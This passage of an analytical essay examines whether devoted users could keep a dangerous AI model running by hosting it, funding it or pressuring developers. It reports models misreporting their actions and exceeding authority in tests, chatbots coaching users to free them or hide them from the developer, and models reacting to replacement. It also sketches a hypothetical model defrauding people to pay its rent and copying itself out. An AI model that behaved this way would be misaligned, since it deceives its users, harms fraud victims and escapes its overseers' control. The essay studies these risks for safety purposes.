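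Volunteers also switch their computers off. If each of the 66 volunteers is available 95% of the time, all of them are available at once only 3% of the time. With two volunteers for each part of the model, at least one copy of every part is available about 85% of the time, and with three, about 99%. So 198 reliable volunteers with the right cards could keep Kimi K3 running, though slowly.

Such a network would be harder to shut down than a rented machine. No single volunteer could stop the model by leaving, and the police would have to find many homes, perhaps in several countries. But the volunteers would have to recruit one another and agree on software, which is difficult to do in secret. They could still stop the model if enough of them changed their minds.

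### What fans have paid for so far

GPT-4o's supporters paid for subscriptions and API use, travelled to a vigil, and spent many hours on petitions and saved personas. The accounts of their campaign don't describe anyone renting machines to host a frontier-scale model. This is weak evidence of whether they would, because they didn't have the model's weights.

Their subscriptions show that some would pay a regular amount. ChatGPT Plus has long cost $20 a month in the United States. If the 472 people who wanted the weights each contributed that much, they would have $9,440 a month, enough to cover the eight processors at Thunder Compute's price but not at $2.50 an hour. Many of the 472 probably signed without any thought of paying, and some may not have been subscribers.

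The people known to have run the largest models at home are mostly hardware or programming enthusiasts. The user ciprianveg and his brother pooled their computers to find out what a bigger cluster could do, and he was soon looking forward to the next DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models. In *Running Kimi K3 on 24 DGX Spark Systems*, the owner of 24 of these small computers asks how to spread the model across them. Neither project appears to have been motivated by devotion to a single model.

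These cases make it more believable that a fan could do the same, because they show private individuals spending tens of thousands of dollars without expecting to earn it back. But they also suggest that people would host a dangerous open-weight model even if it had no fans, since enthusiasts download each large model within days of its release to see whether they can run it.

### Falling prices and growing models

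The price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly on most measures. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it charged developers $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Kimi K3 costs $3 and $15, according to Thunder Compute, and scores 29 points higher on Epoch's index. This comparison makes the newer model look slightly cheaper than it is, because models that reason before they answer use more tokens for the same task.

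The largest models have grown. Kimi went from 1 trillion parameters in K2.7 Code to 2.8 trillion in K3, which appeared less than two months later. At 4 bits, the older model fits on one machine with eight H100s, while the newer one needs three of these machines. Mistral's largest open model grew by about half in under a year. Memory has not reliably become cheaper, and members of the Nvidia forum complained in 2026 that its price was making all their equipment expensive.

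Someone attached to a particular model gains less from falling prices than these figures suggest, because most of the drop comes from new, smaller models that can do what once took a large one. gpt-oss-20b scores higher than GPT-4o on Epoch's index and needs only about a dozen gigabytes, but it is a different model. A supporter who insists on the original weights benefits only from cheaper hardware and better serving software. If rental prices fell by a quarter each year, the machine that costs $14,600 a month in the example would still cost about $6,200 a month after three years.

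Falling prices matter more than growing models for the danger from a fixed level of ability, such as knowing enough to help someone make a pathogen. Each year more people can afford to run a model at that level, and eventually one devoted user can do it on a home computer. By then criminals and curious people can too, so *h₀*, the chance of catastrophe without devoted users' help, has also risen. Cheaper hosting therefore makes devoted users more likely to host a dangerous model, but it also lowers the chance that their hosting will determine whether a catastrophe happens.

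The growth in model size matters more if a rogue AI has to match the strongest systems of its day, either to compete with them for money or to get past their defences. Its supporters would then face higher running costs with each new generation, and any copy they could afford would usually lag behind the strongest systems. This weakens the strong conclusion more than the weak one, because a single wealthy supporter could still keep one recent model running while it was near the frontier.

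## Whether fans would act on a model's goals

A supporter who can afford to run a large model may still refuse to help it harm anyone. Premise 5 is that supporters would not withdraw in time, which depends on what they do once a model's aims differ from their own. Most of the evidence about GPT-4o's supporters concerns milder cases.

### Four attitudes

People who discuss a model's fans often mix up four attitudes: enjoying the model, wanting it to keep running, doing what it asks, and sharing its goals. A user shares the model's goals if she would want the same outcome even if the model had never mentioned it.

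People can enjoy a model, want it to continue, do what it asks, or care about its goals, and evidence for one of these is poor evidence for the next. Daily usage figures show at most that people enjoy a model, and many of them would switch to another without complaint. The #keep4o petitions and the posts Lai studied show that some people want GPT-4o to continue, but not that anyone was following its instructions. The users Lopez described, who carry out a persona's projects, seem to be doing what a model asks. But they may have taken up a project only because they liked the character who proposed it, and may drop it when they tire of the character.

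The attitudes don't have to come in this order. A man might follow a model's instructions to open a bank account because it pays him, even if he has never enjoyed talking to it. Someone who wants civilisation to collapse could share a rogue model's goals but find it tedious to talk to.

The attitude a supporter needs depends on the kind of help he gives. To host a model or pay its bills, he only has to want it to keep running. To pass an identity check for it or lie to the police, he has to be willing to follow its instructions. Sharing the model's goals matters most once the harm is obvious, because a supporter who is only fond of the model then has a strong reason to stop.

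### Traitors and believers

In April 2025 an economist in training argued in an essay on an online forum that most predictions of AI catastrophe assume people would oppose a rogue AI if they knew its goals, but that some would side with it. The essay divides these traitors into "rationalists", who agree with the AI's goals, and "believers", who care about the AI itself.

In its example, an AI whose goal is more paperclips seizes control of all nuclear weapons to make everyone produce paperclips. The rationalists think endless paperclips are worth a few million deaths and like the world peace that comes with a nuclear monopoly. The believers prefer staples and don't see why the AI needs the weapons, but they congratulate it anyway and fight anyone who resists.

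If devoted users ever knowingly help a rogue AI, most of them will probably be believers. Pointing out the consequences might not move them, because they weren't helping for the sake of those consequences. The essay also argues that an AI in contact with billions of people could pick out the few in useful positions. A shutdown system that only an authorised person can operate would then fail if that person were a believer.

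The author calls the essay half serious and held it back for about two years because it lacked numbers, then posted it without them. Its evidence includes AI dating apps, a man who married a virtual singer, and Neuro-sama, an AI character with over 300,000 followers on a streaming site. These examples show that people enjoy AI characters and sometimes love them, but none shows anyone helping an AI against other people.

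### Why most fans might refuse

Fans usually want a model that serves them. A companion with other goals might keep steering conversations towards those goals or asking for money, and its users would probably notice. People who campaigned to keep GPT-4o complained that GPT-5.1 was colder. Users who care this much about how a model treats them may abandon it if it starts treating them worse.

This is less reassuring if the model can pursue its project without mentioning it to the user. On a rented machine that can run 24 conversations at once, the model could remain an affectionate companion in one and use the other 23 for something its user knew nothing about.

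Another reason to expect refusals is that fewer people take part in a campaign when it requires more of them. The petition to keep GPT-4o drew far more people than the vigil did, and research on other campaigns suggests that this pattern is normal.

### From a click to a donation

Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich (2014), in *The Structure of Online Activism*, studied the Save Darfur Cause, a Facebook group that campaigned against genocide in Sudan. They had complete records of who donated through the group and who recruited new members. According to UC San Diego's *Raising an Army of Armchair Activists?*, the records ran from May 2007 to January 2010 and covered more than a million members, of whom 99.76% never donated and 72.19% never recruited anyone. Joining a Facebook group takes about as little effort as signing a petition, though the two are not the same.

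Several critics replied on the journal's website. Zeynep Tufekci argued that people who campaign for distant strangers may behave differently from people who campaign in their own interests. This objection matters here because GPT-4o's supporters wanted the model back for themselves. Bridgit Evans, who had worked in the Save Darfur movement, wrote that people had never trusted Facebook with donations. Lewis replied to a similar point that anyone unwilling to give a single dollar online was probably doing little for Darfur elsewhere, though he admitted this was a hunch.

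Response rates can be low outside Facebook too. NBER's *Charitable Memberships, Volunteering, and Discounts* describes an experiment in which an American civil-rights group sent online appeals to 702,890 people. Membership offers at $35 and $25 each had a response rate of 0.23%. People who responded to the $35 offer gave an average of $45.21.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether signing a petition makes people more or less likely to do something more demanding. NTU's *Signing online petitions dampens donations* (2024) summarises a study of 190 students in Singapore, who each received S$10 (about US$7.56) for taking part. The researchers randomly invited some of them to sign a petition for a cause they supported, then asked everyone how much of the money they would donate to it. Those who signed were half as likely to donate as those who did not. The researchers think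 this is because a small good deed can make people feel they have done their share.

Lee and Hsieh found the opposite in an online experiment after the 2012 shooting in Aurora, Colorado. They invited people to sign a petition for or against gun control, depending on their views, and then asked them to donate part of their payment. Soapbox Engage's *Numbers, consistency, and online petitions*, an article for charities, reports that signers were 1.92 times as likely as non-signers to give to a similar cause. Both experiments involved small sums that the researchers had just promised or handed over, so neither can show who would rent a server for a year.

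The Darfur figures give a rough idea of how much money a petition's signers might raise. If 0.24% of the 23,930 people who signed to keep GPT-4o gave $45.21 each, those 57 donors would raise about $2,577, enough to rent eight processors at $2.50 an hour each for a little over five days. GPT-4o's supporters may well be more generous. Science News' *Online causes may attract more clicks than commitments* makes an exception for people with a burning passion for a cause, which some of the campaigners clearly have.

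### How few would be enough

A few committed fans could be enough to help a model, even if most wouldn't make sacrifices for it. One member of the Darfur group gave $1,500 in a single day, according to a reply by Lewis and colleagues to their critics. On the petition site Change.org, the most active 5% of users account for more than half of all signatures. We can therefore learn little about the most active people from average behaviour.

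Suppose that one devoted user in 100,000 would knowingly help a harmful model. A model with 800,000 such users would have eight willing helpers on average. If one in a hundred of those helpers had the money or skill to host the model, the chance of finding at least one capable helper would be about 8%. With 8 million devoted users, the chance would be about 55%. These rates are invented, but the example shows why the size of a following can matter even when almost everyone in it would refuse to help.

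Committed people may also know one another. In the Darfur group, members were much more likely to donate if the person who recruited them had donated. Meierhenrich said the data couldn't show whether donors influenced their recruits or had friends who resembled them. Either way, a model that found one dedicated supporter might reach others through that person, and they could share the cost of a machine.

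### Helping without knowing the goal

A supporter who hosts a misaligned model helps it even if he doesn't know its goals, because almost any goal is easier to pursue on a running computer. He may think he is keeping a friend alive. The rationalists and believers in the essay both side with the AI knowingly, so neither group includes these unwitting supporters, who may be by far the most common kind of helper.

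Such a person has no reason to give the model everything it needs. A companion that only talks doesn't need a bank account, and a cautious user might keep it off the internet. But a user might also connect it to his email for appointment reminders or let it order his groceries, as many people already do with ordinary assistants.

Unwitting help is also easier to end than deliberate help. A newspaper report or a warning from the model's developer might be enough to make an unwitting helper switch the machine off, whereas a deliberate one might ignore both. A model that relied on unwitting helpers would have to hide its conduct from the people who talked to it most.

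### Whether a model could change what its users want

A model might change users' wishes, which have been treated as fixed so far. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants in total, on how well AI systems persuade people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The AI systems tested included GPT-4o and several other models.

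The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of people they were compared with. They moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours each on paid preparation. Across the first two experiments, 48% of people who had initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

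The fourth experiment involved real money. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. After a conversation of about ten minutes, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic instead. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again and gave those who had been asked for donations a new £1 bonus to divide.

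| Effect compared with the control group | AI | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion, straight after the conversation | 12.9 points | 7.3 points |
| Opinion, 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 points | 0.4 points (not detectable) |
| Donation, straight after the conversation | 21.3p | 6.6p |
| Donation, about 4.5 months later | Not detectable | Not detectable |

The opinion figures in the table cover only people who answered both times.

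Making a donation of this kind takes much less commitment than lasting loyalty. Participants gave part of a small windfall to a well-known charity, and nobody asked them to keep a secret or give again the next month. The researchers had also instructed the AI to seek donations, so the result shows what a model can do when directed to persuade, not that models try to recruit supporters. After four and a half months, the conversation no longer had a measurable effect on what people gave.

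A companion, however, can talk to its user every day, and frequent conversations might renew an effect before it fades. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. They also note that people may be more persuasive with someone who already knows and trusts them. This could give humans an advantage over AI, but a devoted user may also know and trust his AI.

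Affection probably explains little of what the researchers measured. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the systems to replies of human length and speed, the systems made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against an AI. The experiments didn't test whether an AI companion could win loyalty by being kind over many months.

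Participants could also barely tell when a persuader was making false claims, which may matter more to someone hosting a model. The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A user who asked his AI companion where its money came from might therefore believe a false answer.

### What users have done for a chatbot

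A few people have already gone to considerable lengths for a chatbot. Most of the cases in the press involve people who, by their own account or their family's, had delusions. They are very different from someone who signs a petition because she prefers GPT-4o's style, and these cases can't be used to estimate how common such behavior is.

The case closest to the threat model is that of a man from upstate New York who goes by his middle name, James. Gold reports in *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion* that in 2025 James came to believe ChatGPT was sentient and spent nearly $1,000 trying to move it to a computer in his basement. ChatGPT told him what to buy, coached him through the installation and approved the cover story he had given his wife, that he was building something like Amazon's Alexa. James said in Michigan Public's *AI chatbots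 upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) that he also kept the project secret from OpenAI because he feared the company would shut the chatbot down.

James did what ChatGPT asked, spent $1,000 on a computer for it and misled his family. But he didn't have the model's weights, and the computer couldn't have run a frontier-scale model anyway, so he gave it nothing it could use. He described the result as only "very slightly cool". He now thinks an earlier conversation about sentient AI led ChatGPT to play a role, in which case it may have had no goal of escaping, but he was willing to help whether or not it had one.

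A more disturbing case comes from a lawsuit against Google, whose allegations a court would have to test. *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports the claim that Jonathan Gavalas believed Google's Gemini chatbot was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. He paid $250 a month for a premium version, according to the Miami Herald. According to the suit, he went to the area with knives in late September to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* adds that he was allegedly following the chatbot's orders to "liberate" it. No truck came, and he killed himself a few days later. Google replied that Gemini had told him it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line.

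Alexander Taylor, a Florida man diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, threatened OpenAI's executives over Juliet, a character ChatGPT had played. Futurism's *Death Spiral*, citing a New York Times report, says he had become convinced that the company had killed her. In chat logs described in Futurism's *Suicide By Bot*, ChatGPT told him he was right to be angry and should want blood. Police shot him dead when he charged at them with a knife. His threats seem to have come from grief and a wish for revenge, since he thought Juliet was already gone.

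All three men resemble the essay's believers more than its rationalists. They cared about a character, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they had adopted any larger goal of the model's. They would also make poor accomplices, because a model that needed someone to manage a server discreetly for a year would do better with a calm, solvent enthusiast than with a person in crisis.

### A host who finds out

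Suppose a man called Daniel has rented a machine for an open-weight model he calls Iris. The rent is $14,600 a month, far more than he can afford, but Iris covers most of it by doing bookkeeping online for small companies. Then a woman phones to say she has lost $4,000 to an investment adviser she met online and has traced the adviser's account to him. He checks the records and finds dozens of similar payments.

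What Daniel does next may depend on whom he asks. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, spent about three weeks in 2025 believing that he and ChatGPT had made a major mathematical discovery. He asked ChatGPT several times whether the discovery was real, and it reassured him each time. He began to doubt it when the officials he contacted didn't respond, and he stopped believing it after he asked Google's Gemini about the claims. Iris may tell Daniel that a hacker used the account, so he is more likely to learn the truth if he also shows the records to a friend or another AI model.

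He could stop without destroying Iris. He could shut down the machine, keep the weights on a disk and decide later what to do with them. He could also cut off its internet access and go on talking to it, which would end the fraud and leave him what he values. But without the stolen money he would soon be unable to pay the rent, and would lose Iris at its present size. This gives him a financial reason to believe any explanation that lets the work continue.

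He could blame his own careless instructions, or decide that Iris didn't understand what it was doing and will stop now that he has explained. Like James, he may have told his family a cover story, and admitting the fraud would mean admitting that the story was false.

He might also hide what happened because he is afraid. The machine and the account are in his name, so the police will come to him first. He could switch Iris off that night, delete the records and tell nobody. That would end the danger from his copy, but other people running the same model would get no warning.

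The cases of people who have broken away from a chatbot give some reason to think Daniel would stop. Two users seem to have been persuaded by a stranger's story when their own doubts had not been enough. James was about halfway through a newspaper article on Brooks when he recognised his own situation, and he then looked for professional help. Nicholls had spent six months and a lot of money on a project that came out of his conversations with ChatGPT when he learned about Brooks from television, according to CBS News.

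However, James and Brooks gave up because they discovered that their beliefs were false. Daniel has discovered that Iris steals, and Iris may be as affectionate as ever. He is more like someone who learns that his brother is a thief. Some people in that position call the police, and others help their brother hide. Reporters are also more likely to hear from people who got out. Michigan Public describes a support group that Brooks helped found, where some members who have broken away from their chatbots still speak of them with reverence. One of the group's founders has given up hope of reconnecting with his wife, whose involvement with ChatGPT ended their marriage.

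Even if Daniel stops, he may take too long. James's delusion lasted nine weeks. If Iris made $500 a day from fraud, it would have $31,500 by then, enough to rent a second machine of the same kind for two months. It would still need someone to open the account, but it could pay a stranger to do that. By the time Daniel turned off his machine, another copy could be running under a name he didn't know.

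## Whether public devotion can delay the withdrawal of a dangerous model

Users who can't obtain a model's weights or pay for a server can still try to keep it running by making its withdrawal expensive, embarrassing or legally awkward for the developer. GPT-4o's supporters succeeded in August 2025, when OpenAI restored the model within days of withdrawing it. Such pressure can protect a model only while its developer still runs it and hesitates to shut it down.

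### How users apply pressure

Users can make a withdrawal expensive by cancelling their subscriptions. If 800,000 people who each paid $20 a month for ChatGPT cancelled over GPT-4o, OpenAI would lose $192 million a year. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion would lose just under 1% of it, and would save the cost of serving those customers. A small firm that sells AI companions is more vulnerable. If half of its subscribers came for one character, withdrawing that character might bankrupt the firm, and its managers would know this when deciding how to respond to a warning about the model.

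Bad publicity can hurt a company more than lost fees, but campaigners don't control what reporters write. The press has covered people who loved GPT-4o and also people whose months-long delusions ChatGPT encouraged.

Lawsuits can also delay or hasten a model's withdrawal. A user could ask a court to keep a model running while it hears her case, though she would need a legal basis, such as a broken promise. Altman's reported remark that OpenAI had no plans to retire GPT-4o is probably too vague for that. The families who sued OpenAI gave it a reason to retire the model. But a company facing such a suit may have to keep the model's weights as evidence, even after it ends the service.

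The effect of lobbying depends on how many people take part and where they live. If half of the 800,000 were American, each of the 435 House districts would have, on average, about 920 of them among some 760,000 residents. That is enough for a steady stream of letters, but probably not to outweigh a warning from security officials.

People who claim that a model has rights are harder to satisfy, because a refund or a better replacement doesn't address their complaint. They may also persuade people who have never used the model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, quotes one user who compared Claude Sonnet 3.6, when told it would be retired, to a person who has just received a fatal diagnosis. He also quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who can't take seriously the idea that an old Claude model has morally relevant preferences about staying in service. Someone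 who believes that switching a model off kills it will want strong evidence of danger before accepting a shutdown, and in an emergency the evidence may be weak.

### What a delay could cost

How much harm a delay does depends on whether the harm can become irreversible. If a model helps criminals steal $1 million a day, a week's delay costs the victims $7 million. A model that might copy its weights to another machine is more dangerous, since switching off the original afterwards would leave the copy running.

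Suppose that such a model has a 2% chance of escaping on any given day. Over *t* days, the chance that it escapes is

1 − 0.98^*t*.

The hypothetical model's chance of escaping is about 13% after a week and 97% after six months, and six months is roughly how much longer GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT because of its supporters. A real model's chance of escaping might be close to zero, as GPT-4o's seems to have been, and then even a long delay would do little harm.

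Supporters also need time to organise. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and OpenAI announced GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT about two weeks ahead. A developer would give no notice in an emergency, so most protest would begin after the model was shut off. Campaigners could then do harm mainly by getting the model restored before anyone had fixed it.

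Managers might also delay a withdrawal because they expect an outcry, for example by asking for one more test first. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this influence, because there would be no petition or announcement to show when it began.

### Three withdrawals compared

Developers have withdrawn or held back models for several reasons, with very different numbers of users affected.

| Model | Reason | Time taken | User resistance |
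|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | It flattered users and endorsed harmful ideas | About five days from the start of its release to the end of the rollback | Little; most public complaints were about the update itself |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | A US government order, after researchers bypassed its safeguards | Less than five hours from the order; it returned after 19 days | Some users missed it, but they had had it for only three days |
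| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | It misreported its actions and exceeded its authority in tests | OpenAI cancelled the release before the planned launch in October | No known protest |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the April rollback of a model update day by day. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

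The update was arguably misaligned, though mildly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The public largely agreed, and VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread complaints. After the rollback, anyone who liked GPT-4o still had a version of it that was only days older. Users have much less reason to protest when a developer can go back to the previous version than when it removes a model entirely.

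Users' approval did more to get the update released than to keep it in service. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it based on their response. The update's training had also included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks helped make the model too agreeable. These users made a faulty model look good by enjoying it, without having to campaign for it, and a developer that relies on such ratings could make the same mistake with a more dangerous model.

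The suspension of Fable 5 was faster. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute, and lost access at 9:59pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order.

Anthropic itself made the strongest public objection. It complied, but argued that a narrow way around its safeguards did not justify recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion,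 but if it was right, the government had reacted to a minor problem, and users who remember that may be less willing to believe the next warning.

### A model without a public

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done in some tests, and that it tended to exceed what users had authorised without checking with them. It also sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

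These faults are closer to what people fear from a rogue AI than flattery is, yet OpenAI could shelve the model without a public fight. People may have wanted a better model in October, but nobody outside OpenAI had spent a year talking to this one. A developer can therefore avoid the problem of devoted users by finding dangers before launch, but its tests may miss them. The April 2025 update did well in OpenAI's checks, and the company discovered the flattery only after the update had reached users.

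An unreleased model can still have defenders inside the company. When Anthropic explained why it had kept Claude Opus 3 available, it wrote that many people inside and outside the company loved the model. Employees may use a new model for months before its launch, and a few may have access to its weights. One employee attached to a shelved model could therefore do more for it than thousands of petitioners. A company can also keep a model it has shelved, and OpenAI plans to keep refining the one behind GPT-6.1 Astra.

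### Whether developers hold firm

Developers usually carry out the retirements they announce. By 30 November 2026, Anthropic had retired 20 versions of Claude, many of which had admirers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite a larger campaign than the one that had saved it six months earlier. So public devotion can't reliably keep a model in service, even when supporters have weeks to prepare.

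But these were routine retirements, and holding firm saved the developers money and freed computers they wanted for newer models. If a company had to withdraw its best-selling model because of a danger, it would lose revenue, and its business customers would probably complain more effectively than its devoted fans. Routine retirements are therefore weak evidence of how firm a company would be when a withdrawal was costly. It would also be hard to tell how much of any delay was due to the fans and how much to the company's wish to keep selling the model.

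Anthropic usually keeps to its schedule for withdrawing models, but it made an exception for Opus 3 partly because users loved it. This shows that users' affection can delay a withdrawal. But Anthropic considered Opus 3 safe, and described it as its most aligned model up to March 2024, when it was released. There is no similar case of users' fondness leading a developer to keep a model it believed to be dangerous.

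Public devotion is most likely to delay a model's withdrawal when the evidence of danger is ambiguous. A developer that has watched its model attack a hospital will probably ignore a petition to keep it running. But if a developer's researchers are split over whether a model is dangerous, the prospect of angry customers might persuade it to delay the withdrawal.

### What governments can order

A government can order a withdrawal even if the developer would rather please its users. The order against Fable 5 was an export control, which Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls an escalation in the American use of such controls. The order barred only foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched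 both models off for everyone.

An export control is an awkward way to stop a dangerous model, because a developer that could check nationality might have gone on serving Americans. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe deployments, but wants the law to set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Such a process would allow a better review of a model wrongly judged dangerous. It would also give the model's supporters more time to organise, unless the law let officials act first and hear objections afterwards.

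The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a more explicit power to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, which could take much longer than the few hours Anthropic had in June. Its power covers only the European market, so the model could keep running for users elsewhere.

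Devoted users can lobby a government as well as a company, but they seem to have had little to do with Fable 5's return. Anthropic describes two weeks of work with the government, Amazon and others, and a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5's users got it back on 1 July with the new filter, which also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

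An order to withdraw a model works best when the model is closed, because nobody can recall weights that have been downloaded. Closed models are also the kind that public pressure can protect from withdrawal.

### Keeping the weights as a compromise

A developer could try to reduce resistance by promising to preserve retired models. Anthropic made such a promise in November 2025 for publicly released models and those in significant internal use. The Decoder reports that Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to think and behave, repeats the pledge for deployed models.

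Anthropic's main safety reason for retiring models differently is how some Claude models have behaved in tests when they faced replacement. It hopes the changes will make retirement less alarming to models. It also wants to limit the loss to users who value a particular model and to let researchers study old ones. Its most speculative reason is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

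Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, rejects the safety reason. He argues that if developers need a policy to avoid provoking an AI, they should never have deployed it. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, disagrees. He argues that developers should build a record of cooperation because future models will know how developers treated earlier ones. Haggstrom's principle is a good reason not to release such a model, but it gives less guidance to a company that has already released one. But the pledge to store models may not reassure a model that wants to keep running, and nobody has shown that it changes how models behave.

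Anthropic also interviews models before it retires them and records their preferences, without promising to act on them. Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then published a guide for those users. Opus 3 asked for somewhere to publish its reflections, and Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Some of the model's admirers told Mowshowitz's readers that Sonnet 3.6 would have answered differently with an outside interviewer. He replied that the model might not reveal its real preferences in either setting.

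### Whether storage satisfies supporters

Most of GPT-4o's campaigners wanted to talk to the model, which they can't do if it is only stored. Anthropic suggests in its guide that users ask Claude to write instructions that recreate the qualities they liked, but admits that such methods are limited. It hopes to make past models available again at some point, but has given no date.

Storing a model addresses the fear that its developer will destroy it for good. A person who thinks that models may have rights could accept a pause more easily than a deletion, and a developer could act on a weak warning knowing that it could reverse the decision. In an emergency, being able to reverse the decision might be the most useful thing about an archive. But campaigners can also keep asking the developer to restore the model, because it still exists.

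Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should go further and keep its major models available, even if they are slow and expensive to use. He accepts that this is costly, because a company must either keep a copy of each model ready or start one on request. A commentator he quotes suggests letting a trusted third party run the models. Mowshowitz considers it unreasonable to ask Anthropic to publish the weights, which would expose its trade secrets. Publication would also be the worst option for safety if a model later turned out to be dangerous.

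### The security cost of an archive

Haggstrom imagines Anthropic discovering, some time after launching a model, that the model has extremely dangerous abilities in biological weapons, hacking or improving itself. Anthropic would need to switch the model off quickly, and he argues that keeping its weights might be reckless because an outsider could steal them or an AI could copy them out. He concludes that if such an emergency is plausible, Anthropic should not have promised to keep the weights.

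The risk of theft accumulates for as long as a model's archive exists. If thieves had a 0.5% chance of stealing it in any year, they would have about a 5% chance over ten years. For most models, the theft would matter less each year, but this may not be true of a model with dangerous biological knowledge.

Storing a model is still safer than serving it, because a model in use has its weights on many connected machines, while an archived one can sit on a few encrypted disks with no network connection. The company could split the encryption key between several people so that no employee who loved the model could take it alone. A reader of Haggstrom's essay proposed keeping a dangerous model offline in a maximum-security facility, where researchers could study it until a fixed deletion date. Deleting it immediately would remove the risk of theft but make it harder to learn what had gone wrong.

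Anthropic asks Claude in its constitution not to resist a shutdown or try to escape, and to treat anyone who has stolen its weights as having no authority over it. This may help if the training works, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's values may not turn out as intended. A thief could also retrain the model.

Mowshowitz also notes that the pledge lasts only as long as Anthropic does. If the company failed, its creditors might want to sell the weights, and a group of rich admirers could bid for them. He suggests that Anthropic commit to letting others take over the archive until the weights are safe to release. Anthropic could also state now when it would delete a model for safety reasons, since its November 2025 pledge includes no such exception. Adding one after a dangerous model had attracted a following would be much harder, because supporters would see the change as a broken promise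 to the model they loved.

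## When user help would change the outcome: four cases

Devoted users could help a dangerous model by hosting it, paying for it or making its developer hesitate to shut it down. Their help changes the outcome only if the model would not have survived without it, so a following that saves one model could make no difference to another.

### A product of four factors

A simple product gives a rough measure of users' counterfactual contribution:

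added risk ≈ *m* × *w* × *u* × *L*

*m* is the chance that the model is misaligned and capable of serious harm, and *w* is the chance that its weights are somewhere its developer doesn't control. *u* is how much users raise the model's chance of survival, and *L* is the chance of a catastrophe if it survives. Survival means that the model keeps running and nobody who wants to stop it can. A stored copy doesn't count until someone runs it.

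The earlier formula for added risk included the chance that a following forms. This formula assumes the following exists and treats the location of the weights as a separate factor.

Because the factors multiply, even a huge following adds almost no risk when any factor is close to zero. If fans could raise a model's chance of survival by 50 percentage points, but the weights had a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting out, the added risk would be at most 1 in 20,000. *L* can also be tiny. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that some self-copying systems might spread widely and still be far from able to cause large-scale harm.

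There is also a ceiling on *u*. Let *v* be the model's chance of surviving without fans, *n* the number of supporters who try to save it, and *k* the chance that any one of them succeeds. If they succeed or fail independently,

*u* = (1 − *v*) × (1 − (1 − *k*)^*n*).

If 1,000 supporters each have a 0.1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. This makes *u* about 0.51 for a model that had a 20% chance of surviving anyway, and about 0.006 for one that had a 99% chance. With 10,000 supporters, *u* rises to 0.80 for the first model but only to 0.01 for the second, and adding more supporters can't raise either value further.

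### A retired closed model

GPT-4o's supporters don't have its weights, so *w* is close to zero. *m* is low too, because the model is weak by current standards.

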